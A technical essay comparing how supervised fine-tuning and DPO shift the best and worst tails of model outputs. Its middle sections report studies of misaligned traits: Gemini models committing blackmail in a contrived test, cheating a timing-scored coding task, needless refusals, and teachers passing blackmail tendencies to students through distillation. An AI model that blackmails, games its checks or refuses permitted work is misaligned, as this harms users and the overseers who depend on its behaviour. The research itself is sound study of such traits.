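$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

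Here $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sample equals the example and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with that reward would have the same formula without the division by $\pi_\theta$. If the model gives the example a probability of 0.001, reinforcement learning would sample it about once in a thousand tries, so its average update would be small. Dividing by 0.001 cancels this exactly, so SFT updates the model as strongly as if every sample were the example. A rare bad example in the data gets the same strong update.

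Wu and colleagues regard this weight as a flaw that makes training unstable and encourages overfitting. Their alternative, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. They plotted the probabilities that a model gave to tokens in its training set before and after training. SFT raised probabilities overall, but mostly those of the least likely tokens, and the share of tokens with the highest probabilities barely grew. DFT raised the probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others, so more tokens ended up at both extremes. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods had the same effect, but it was weaker. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

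This pattern fits the view that SFT trains a model to cover everything in its data, while the other methods are selective. It doesn't show which tail of answer quality changed, because a token such as a comma can be unlikely without making the answer bad.

SFT's strong push improved accuracy more than DFT did on factual questions, but less on mathematics. On five mathematics benchmarks, SFT raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 15.9% to 18.0%, and DFT raised it to 31.6%. On factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a fact the model hasn't learned consists of such tokens.

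### Teacher answers and the model's own best answers

The strong push can raise the upper tail only if the examples are better than what the model already produces. Even the model's best samples don't meet this condition, so the examples have to come from another source, such as a stronger teacher.

Suppose we sample $n$ answers to each prompt, keep the best according to a perfect judge, and train the model until its answers have the same distribution as the kept ones. The best answer falls in the bottom share $u$ of the old distribution only if all $n$ answers do, which happens with probability $u^n$. The new model's quantile at level $u$ is therefore the old model's quantile at level $u^{1/n}$. With $n = 4$, the new 5th percentile is the old 47th, the new median is the old 84th, and the new 95th is the old 98.7th.

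The bottom moves much further in rank than the top. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as common, so with $n = 4$ a one-in-a-million insight would turn up at most four times in a million. Keeping every correct answer instead of the single best has a similar effect. If a quarter of the model's attempts are correct, a model that fits the correct ones perfectly gives no wrong answers and produces each correct one four times as often. In theory, then, a model that imitates its own best answers mainly improves its lower tail, which is the opposite of what the tail claim predicts for imitation.

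Real training falls well short of this ideal. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these raised average accuracy from 15.9% to 24.0%. DPO on 100,000 pairs built from the model's own samples reached 23.2%. With data from the same source, the two methods' average accuracies differed by less than a point, but averages can't show whether the methods changed the tails differently.

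Training on the model's own correct answers also worked better than training on 100,000 worked solutions from an outside dataset, which had brought its score to 18.0%. Outside answers can help far more. Fu and colleagues used SFT on other models' answers to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 34.0% to 47.3%. The gain from training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is still the clearest evidence about the upper tail.

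Training on the strongest model's answers doesn't always give the best results. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) collected answers from several models and trained the student on those that suited its own distribution. This worked better than training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the comparison. SFT on another model's outputs can also damage existing abilities, according to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which reduces the damage by mixing in some of the student's own outputs.

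The effect of imitation also depends on the student's earlier training. When Fu and colleagues applied SFT to a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, its average score fell from 49.4% to 37.4%.

### TailSFT and the coverage of good answers

Even good examples can shrink the upper tail if SFT keeps raising the probability of answers that the model already gives often, because the extra probability has to come from other answers, some of them good. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, change SFT to prevent this. They measure the problem with a coverage profile. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution that the examples come from and $\pi$ is the model, the profile at scale $N$ is

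$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage measure is the share of example answers that the model produces at most $1/N$ as often as it should, so lower is better. Once the model produces an answer more often than that, making the answer even more likely doesn't improve coverage, although it still lowers the SFT loss.

TailSFT first records the original model's loss on every example. In each training batch, it compares the current loss with the recorded one, skips the examples whose loss has fallen most, and trains on the rest. The "tail" in its name means the examples the model hasn't learned yet, not the low end of answer quality.

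Malladi and colleagues first tested TailSFT on an artificial task in which each prompt describes a network with eight valid routes between two points. They pretrained a small model on random valid routes, then used SFT to teach it the one route that earned the reward. Standard SFT had the lowest loss and the best pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler ways of skipping examples the model had already learned had much better pass@8.

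They also analyze an idealized target that keeps only the original model's good answers, in their original proportions. They prove that, with the right setting, TailSFT's rule covers this target at least as well as standard SFT or a rule that skips every example above a fixed probability. The comparison with standard SFT is a weak result, because one extreme setting of TailSFT's rule skips nothing and is therefore standard SFT. The theorem also doesn't identify the right setting.

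The experiments on real tasks are more informative. Malladi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on four datasets and tested it on mathematics and programming benchmarks, giving 18 combinations. Compared with standard SFT, TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of them, by up to 17 points. Pass@1 rose in nine and fell in the other nine. In one combination, on a test of reasoning about program inputs, pass@16 rose from 59.8% to 68.1% while pass@1 fell from 28.5% to 26.5%, meaning that more problems had at least one correct answer among 16 even though wrong answers became more common overall.

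Standard SFT often narrowed what the model could already do. Malladi and colleagues used pass@1 to estimate how much standard SFT had raised or lowered the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts on problems that the base model sometimes solved. In 11 combinations, the losses outweighed the gains. TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems in ten of the 11 and left it about the same in the other. The estimate excludes problems that the base model almost never solved, where a good teacher would help most. But for problems the base model sometimes solved, it is direct evidence against the idea that imitation generally improves the upper tail.

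The extra coverage helped in later training. After GRPO, a common form of RLVR, models that started from TailSFT scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher on pass@1 than models that started from standard SFT in all five comparisons. In the three programming comparisons, the TailSFT models had lower pass@1 before GRPO. Li, Wu and colleagues report a similar result for preference training in *Select Before Use*, where the SFT model with the lowest loss on held-out data is often not the best starting point.

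### Gemini's safety traits

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026 by Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and colleagues, gives evidence that imitation also affects a model's bad habits. If imitation mainly affected the best answers, those habits should depend largely on later training. The researchers took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining, applied SFT with Gemini's own data, and compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

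The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals, and cheating on a programming task scored by a timing script. They also included 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones on all the tests. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, but cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

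The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, or show that later training can't change these traits. One reader commented on Google DeepMind's post that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may simply be weak.

### Removing bad examples and replacing them

When SFT causes a bad habit, deleting the examples that show it is often a poor fix. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, investigates why, using three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when a user keeps calling it wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and committing blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

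The team considered seven explanations:

- Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter.
- The answers carry the trait in hidden patterns, an effect known as subliminal learning.
- SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it takes on habits that pretraining texts attribute to Gemini.
- The remaining examples still fit an assistant with the trait better than one without it.
- The SFT prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining.
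- Some prompts encourage the trait whatever the answers say.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data could remove it.

To narrow down the cause, they trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model doubted the date and committed blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and results were similar with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The answers were therefore the main cause of both traits, rather than the prompts or pretraining. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

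Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic found that it fails when teacher and student have different base models, as they did here. Hidden transfer may still happen in other ways. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a teacher's biases can reach a student from another model family, and warns that these biases can survive a filter for harmful actions.

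The team then changed the teacher on small groups of prompts. About 7% of the prompts led to an answer that mentioned a date, and about 5% led to role-play. The trained model doubted the date when Gemini answered only the date prompts and Olmo's teachers answered the rest, and it stopped doubting the date when the teachers were swapped. Changing the teacher on the role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, almost nothing changed.

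In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with public models. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, committed blackmail in nearly every run, while the student, an NVIDIA model, did so in 4.7% of runs.

| Student's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
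| The same, with another model's answers to the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The SFT gradient partly explains this. Deleting a bad example stops training the model toward the bad answer but doesn't train it away from that answer, so its behavior on similar prompts depends on what it generalizes from the other examples. Replacing the bad answer raises the probability of a different answer to the same prompt, which lowers the probability of the bad one. Imitation can therefore improve the lower tail if good examples cover the situations where the model goes wrong.

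Conmy's test of political censorship supports the same conclusion. A student model trained on a Chinese model's answers denied about 35% of documented facts on sensitive topics, even though he had removed every answer that a classifier flagged as China-related. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers reduced the rate to about 5%. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* also found that fine-tuning on chats that demonstrate good traits instilled them robustly, even in unfamiliar situations.

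Deleting training examples can remove a habit that comes from a narrow set of them. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless chats, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model judged most suspect brought this to zero, compared with 13.9% after random removal. But on a sample of Olmo 3's ordinary SFT data, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit rarely worked better than removing a random 10%. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the other habits before SFT, as part of a general assistant character that almost any chat data would bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits but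 didn't increase refusals.

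## How a contrastive loss lowers rejected answers

SFT lowers the probability of a bad answer only as a side effect of raising that of a good one, while DPO lowers it directly because its loss includes a term for the rejected answer. The loss also has a matching term for the chosen answer, so the rejected term alone doesn't mean that DPO works mainly on bad answers.

### The DPO gradient and its weight

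Write $\Delta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$ for the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model's probabilities are constants that drop out. This leaves the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

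A training step against this gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. SFT on the chosen answer has only the upward push, with a constant weight of 1.

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. It starts at 0.5, drops to 0.27 when $\beta\Delta = 1$ and to 0.05 when $\beta\Delta = 3$. If training on other pairs has made $\Delta$ negative for this one, the factor rises above 0.5, so DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

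Because the factor depends only on the gap, a fall in the rejected answer's log-probability also weakens the push on the chosen answer. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 30 while the chosen answer's stays the same. The factor drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the push on the chosen answer is about a tenth of what it was initially.

Some developers add an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight $\alpha$, to keep pushing its probability up. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the combined push on the chosen answer is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is at least ten times the DPO part, and its share grows as the DPO part shrinks. The mixture therefore learns from good answers mostly by imitation, so it is a poor test of how a contrastive loss affects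 the upper tail.

### The slope-ratio argument

The best-known mathematical argument that DPO favors the lower tail comes from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They describe the model by two ratios, $x_1 = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ for the chosen answer and $x_2$, defined in the same way, for the rejected one. The loss on a pair becomes

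$$L = -\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

and, because $\Delta = \log(x_1/x_2)$, its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{x_2}$$

The slope for the chosen answer divided by the slope for the rejected one is $x_2/x_1$ in absolute value. At the start of training, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, so the slopes are equal. Once the chosen answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the chosen answer's slope is a quarter of the rejected one's. In general the slope ratio is $e^{-\Delta}$, which shrinks quickly as $\Delta$ grows, so lowering the rejected answer's probability soon reduces the loss much faster than raising the chosen one's. Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers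 but does little to teach it good ones.

Feng and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but their conclusion depends on the choice of variables. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses plain probabilities and finds that the chosen answer's slope divided by the rejected answer's is $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ in size. If a model that has not yet had any DPO gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.10, the two slopes are equal by Feng and colleagues' measure, but the chosen answer's slope is five times steeper by Ma and colleagues' measure. In log-probabilities, the slopes for the chosen and rejected answers are $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ and $+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which are equal and opposite throughout training.

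But training adjusts weights, which change logits and, through them, probabilities. In a simple case, every possible answer has its own logit $z$, as each token did in the previous section. The normalizing sum is the same for the chosen and rejected answers, so it cancels, and the loss depends only on $z_w - z_l$. A DPO step then raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. Ma and colleagues also prove this, assuming that the weights affect all logits equally strongly and independently. They still consider the unequal probability slopes a flaw in DPO.

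If a small step moves the two logits by $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the current probabilities, the probabilities change by about

$$\delta p_w = \varepsilon\, p_w\,(1 - p_w + p_l), \qquad \delta p_l = -\varepsilon\, p_l\,(1 + p_w - p_l)$$

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the imbalance with a chosen answer at probability 0.10 and a rejected one at 0.02, where the slope is five times steeper for the rejected answer. In these formulas, the chosen answer's probability rises by $0.092\,\varepsilon$ and the rejected answer's falls by $0.022\,\varepsilon$. The chosen answer therefore moves about four times as far, even though its slope is shallower. Each unit of probability taken from the rejected answer reduces the loss more than a unit added to the chosen one, but the rejected answer has little probability left to lose.

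Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the slopes are balanced in log-probabilities. Their method, AdaDPO, equalizes the probability slopes instead, by pushing the chosen answer's log-probability at most twice as hard as the rejected answer's. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and AdaDPO, trying 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers to 805 requests, the best AdaDPO run won 48.3% of comparisons after correction for length, and the best DPO run won 46.4%. On two other benchmarks, the difference between the methods was within the margin of error. If the slope imbalance made DPO neglect good answers, correcting it should have helped more than this, though none of these tests measured the tails.

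### Ten equally likely answers

Suppose a model can give ten answers to a prompt, each with its own logit and a probability of 0.1. One is the chosen answer and another is the rejected one. A DPO step raises the chosen answer's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's logit by 1. An SFT step of size 1 on the chosen answer raises its logit by 0.9 and lowers each of the other nine by 0.1.

| | Before | After DPO step | After SFT step |
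|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.232 |
| Rejected answer | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.085 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Chance of the chosen answer among eight samples | 57% | 89% | 88% |
| Chance of the rejected answer among eight samples | 57% | 24% | 51% |

Both steps raise the probability of the chosen answer about equally, but only DPO lowers the rejected answer more than the other alternatives. The difference grows with further training. If DPO raises the chosen answer's logit by 3 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, their probabilities become 0.71 and 0.002. When SFT has brought the chosen answer to the same 0.71, the rejected answer is still at 0.032.

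The example supports the lower-tail half of the tail claim but contradicts the upper-tail half, since imitation has no advantage with the good answer. In this simple setting, DPO greatly reduces the lower tail only if the rejected answers in the data make up most of it. If all eight remaining answers were as bad as the rejected one, the total chance of a bad answer would be 75% after the DPO step and 77% after the SFT step.

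### What the minimum of the loss allows

A fully trained SFT model and a fully trained DPO model can look very different. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, show this with three possible answers and a single preference pair:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
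| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For this pair, the DPO loss equals

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.3\;\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{0.2\;\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

A contrastive loss approaches zero as the rejected answer's probability does, as long as the chosen answer keeps some fixed probability above zero. That probability can be lower than it was under the reference model, and the loss would still approach zero if it were only 0.001. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen answer has a probability of 1.

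The table closely follows an example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which attributes the problem to the narrow coverage of preference data. No pair includes the third answer, so the loss does not constrain its probability, whether it is better than the chosen answer or far worse. Yin and colleagues see a possible benefit in this when the task is to write efficient code. The chosen program may not be the fastest, and DPO can still raise the probability of a better program that is not in the data.

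The table shows outcomes the loss permits, but training does not necessarily lead to them. If the logits are independent, a DPO step that raises the chosen answer's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 1 takes this reference model to probabilities of 0.59 for the chosen answer, 0.05 for the rejected answer and 0.36 for everything else. Further steps move the chosen answer's probability toward 1. In real training, the chosen answer often loses probability, but that must come from something this simple model leaves out, such as weights shared between answers.

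Whatever variables we use, a log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. A chosen answer that starts at probability 0.3 can gain at most 1.2 in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap has to reach about 29 before the weight drops to a tenth of its initial value, so the rejected answer's log-probability must fall by at least 28. This limit matters most for short answers, since a 200-token answer might start with a log-probability of −100, which leaves plenty of room to rise.

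### When pushing down bad answers helps

Tajwar and colleagues did much of the early experimental work on this question in 2024. They began with an artificial task where the exact reward is known. Each prompt is one token, and each answer is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The task had two versions, one where the model rarely produced the highest-reward answers and one where it often did. All methods learned from a fixed set of answers. One method imitated the best of several answers, and a variant added a term that lowered the probability of the worse ones.

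The added term greatly improved the results in both versions and brought them close to those of IPO, a contrastive relative of DPO. Since training with and without the term differed only in the downward push, this is good evidence that the push helps. Contrastive training had a smaller advantage when the model already produced the best answers often. In a simpler task with one-token answers, imitation did better than IPO.

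The same pattern appeared in language models trained to write answers of a certain length. DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the chosen answers (SFT) when the reward favored the shortest answers, which the model seldom wrote. When the reward favored answers of typical length, the two methods did about equally well. On two general preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO raised the average score from a separate reward model more than SFT did.

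These results are some evidence against the claim that imitation is better at improving the best answers. If it were, it should have had the advantage where good answers were rare, but it did worst relative to DPO there. However, Tajwar and colleagues reported averages, so we can't tell how much of DPO's gain came from each tail.

They also tracked the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers to prompts outside the training set. SFT on chosen answers raised both probabilities, even though the model wasn't trained on the rejected answers. In a real model, training on one answer can raise the probability of another answer to the same prompt, because the two share vocabulary, format and often much of their content. This differs from the ten-answer example, where the rejected answer's probability would fall. DPO lowered the probabilities of rejected answers on both datasets. On UltraFeedback,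 where the two answers in a pair often came from models of different ability, it also raised the probabilities of chosen answers.

To explain the difference, Tajwar and colleagues compare two ways of training toward a target distribution $q$ when every answer has its own logit. If $p$ is the model's current distribution, an imitation step again changes each logit in proportion to $q - p$. Reinforcement learning minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, the reverse of the one that imitation minimizes, and one step changes each logit in proportion to

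$$p\,\Bigl[\log \frac{q}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\Bigr]$$

Suppose again that ten answers each have probability 0.1, and that the target gives one bad answer 0.001 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Relative to the other answers, a gradient step of size 1 lowers the bad answer's logit by 0.11 under imitation and by 0.47 under reinforcement learning, which minimizes the reverse divergence. DPO doesn't minimize that divergence, so the calculation is only a guide. A weaker result has been proved for contrastive losses. Some set of pairs always exists for which training with the downward push on rejected answers widens the gap at least as much as training without it.

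Both of these updates shrink with $p$, so they become tiny when a bad answer is already rare. DPO's push on a rejected logit doesn't depend on the answer's probability, so a one-in-a-million blunder in a preference pair gets the same initial push as a common mistake. That could be an advantage for rare failures, provided that someone finds them.

The same property wastes training on answers that are already unlikely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model on dialogue preferences. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.35 on average, which is equivalent to making them about 280 billion times less likely. They then weakened the rejected answer's term in the loss whenever the typical probability of its tokens fell below about 0.10. This made rejected answers only about 1,500 times less likely, and the chosen answers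 gained probability instead of losing it. No user would notice the difference between the two reductions, so a large fall in rejected log-probability is weak evidence of a better lower tail.

### Which rejected answers help

A model would almost never generate a long rejected answer again word for word, so lowering that answer's probability matters only if similar answers also become less likely. Yin and colleagues tested this on small code-writing models by tracking variants of the answers in 500 training examples. Under DPO, probability fell most for rejected programs and programs similar to them, so the effect does spread to related mistakes.

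In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller model's mistakes made better rejected answers than the trained model's own. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first by SFT on GPT-4o's correct programs and then by DPO on 24,248 new problems. The chosen answers were the same correct GPT-4o programs throughout, while the rejected programs, which all failed at least one test, came from different models. In all 18 combinations, wrong programs from a smaller model gave a higher average success rate than the trained model's own wrong programs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, success rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model increased from 0% to 100%.

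Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes are often near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a near miss might find the largest number but never return a number below zero. Lowering that program's probability also lowers the probability of the correct step. By contrast, a program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in exactly the step that matters. To test this explanation, they drew eight wrong programs per problem from one small model and selected those to which the model being trained assigned either low or high probability. The two groups passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Training on the low-probability programs gave 63.1% success, and training on the high-probability ones gave 61.9%.

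The rejected answers still have to resemble real attempts. For the three largest models, replacing them with gibberish of the same length gave about the same results as further SFT on the chosen programs. This may be because lowering an answer that already has almost no probability frees almost none for other answers. In the ten-answer example, a DPO step that raises the chosen logit by 1 would then take the chosen answer to 0.232, the same as SFT. Wrong programs written for other problems worked better than gibberish at every model size, by up to 1.28 points, and so did the same programs with their tokens shuffled.

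The model was unlikely to write a program for a different problem, so part of DPO's benefit must come from general lessons about code, and only part from removing particular bad answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the trained model can become, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once they differ enough from the chosen ones. The gibberish result fits that argument, but the 3.6-point gain from changing only the source of the rejected programs shows that the choice among wrong answers can matter.

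## Where the removed probability goes

When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the total probability of all other answers rises by the same amount. Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a fraud. The assistant refuses politely 45% of the time, refuses rudely 45% of the time and helps 10% of the time. A preference pair ranks the polite refusal above the rude one, and training cuts rude refusals to 5%. If all 40 points go to polite refusals, the model becomes more pleasant but no safer. If half of them go to helping with the fraud, the rate of harmful answers triples to 30%.

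More generally, suppose training takes probability $\delta$ from a bad answer and a share $s$ of that probability goes to other bad answers. The total chance of a bad answer falls by only $\delta(1-s)$. If the rejected answer was acceptable, like the rude refusal, the chance of a bad answer rises by $\delta s$. The DPO loss doesn't control $s$, as the earlier example with a third answer showed.

### Why both probabilities often fall

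The chosen answer often loses probability along with the rejected one, rather than gaining what the rejected one loses. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. When SFT came first, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries both fell during DPO while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the average showed little trend and the chosen summaries stayed above their starting level. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the joint fall and describes DPO as tending to take both probabilities to zero.

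In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that chosen answers in held-out pairs from UltraFeedback also lost probability. Tajwar and colleagues had seen chosen answers gain probability on the same dataset, so the outcome depends on the model and the training settings as well as on the data.

Some fall is expected when SFT comes first. For any prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

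The right side is zero if the two models are identical and negative otherwise. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers. Developers often train the reference model with SFT on the chosen answers. If it has learned their distribution exactly, the chosen answers have the same distribution as its own, so their average log-probability has to fall too.

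Such a fall can be harmless. If the reference model gives two good answers 50% each and training shifts them to 80% and 20%, their average log-probability drops by 0.22, although the model still produces only good answers. But the identity doesn't limit the size of the fall or show which answers gain probability.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the lost probability to the way a model turns logits into probabilities. Consider one position in an answer, where the model gives token $k$ probability $p_k$. Pushing down a rejected token $l$ is an SFT step with the sign reversed. With step size $\eta$, it lowers the rejected token's logit by $\eta(1-p_l)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta p_k$, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost. For a small step, the log-probability of any other token changes by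 about

$$\eta\,\Bigl(p_k + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr)$$

If the rejected token is already unlikely, this is negative for all but the most likely tokens. The table shows one step of size 2 for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 79% | 31% |
| B | 25% | 16% | 48% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| D | 5% | 0.3% | 6% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 5 percentage points of probability, but A gains 19. The rest comes from B and C, which may be good tokens. Pushing down A instead raises B, C and D. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple classifier, pushing down a rejected label always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other label.

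This didn't happen in the earlier example with ten answers because the upward and downward pushes acted on the same logits, so the terms that depend on $p_k$ cancelled. In longer answers, once the chosen and rejected texts diverge, the downward push acts at positions where no upward push balances it, and shared weights can carry the sharpening to other texts.

Ren and Sutherland looked for this in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words.

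During SFT, the chosen answer gained probability throughout. Rejected answers and rephrasings gained a little at first, because they resemble the chosen answer, and lost probability later. Random strings lost probability from the start. But the chosen answer to a different training question kept gaining probability as a reply to this one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another. Imitating only good answers can therefore add to the lower tail, by making the model more likely to give an answer that belongs to a different question.

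During DPO on off-policy pairs, every kind of answer the researchers tracked became less likely, although the probability fell faster for rephrasings of rejected answers than for rephrasings of chosen ones. The missing probability went to whatever the model already favored. At every position in each chosen answer, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice of next token, and the sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data).

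This concentration acts somewhat like a lower temperature. If the model's most likely answer is good, worst-of-n improves and best-of-n may decline, even if the model has learned nothing new about what makes an answer bad. That pattern would seem to support the tail claim. If the most likely answer is bad, the lower tail gets worse. Ren and Sutherland warn that the most likely tokens may not form a preferred answer and that sharpening can make a model repeat phrases. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also predicts that the distribution will become more peaked as squeezing affects more of an answer's tokens.

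### Displacement between similar answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, give a different account, based on how the model represents the two answers. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

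Each run of their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and one-token answers. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was benign, because the probability moved to variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and after five training steps the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, had risen by 0.40 on average.

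The reversal in OLMo-1B didn't last. By step 25, a lower-case "no" had gained 90 points and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that gained the most. The reported falls are the largest between any two steps of a run, rather than the change from start to finish. Still, displacement occurred with a single prompt and single-token answers, and in models trained without SFT, so neither long answers nor prior SFT can be the whole cause.

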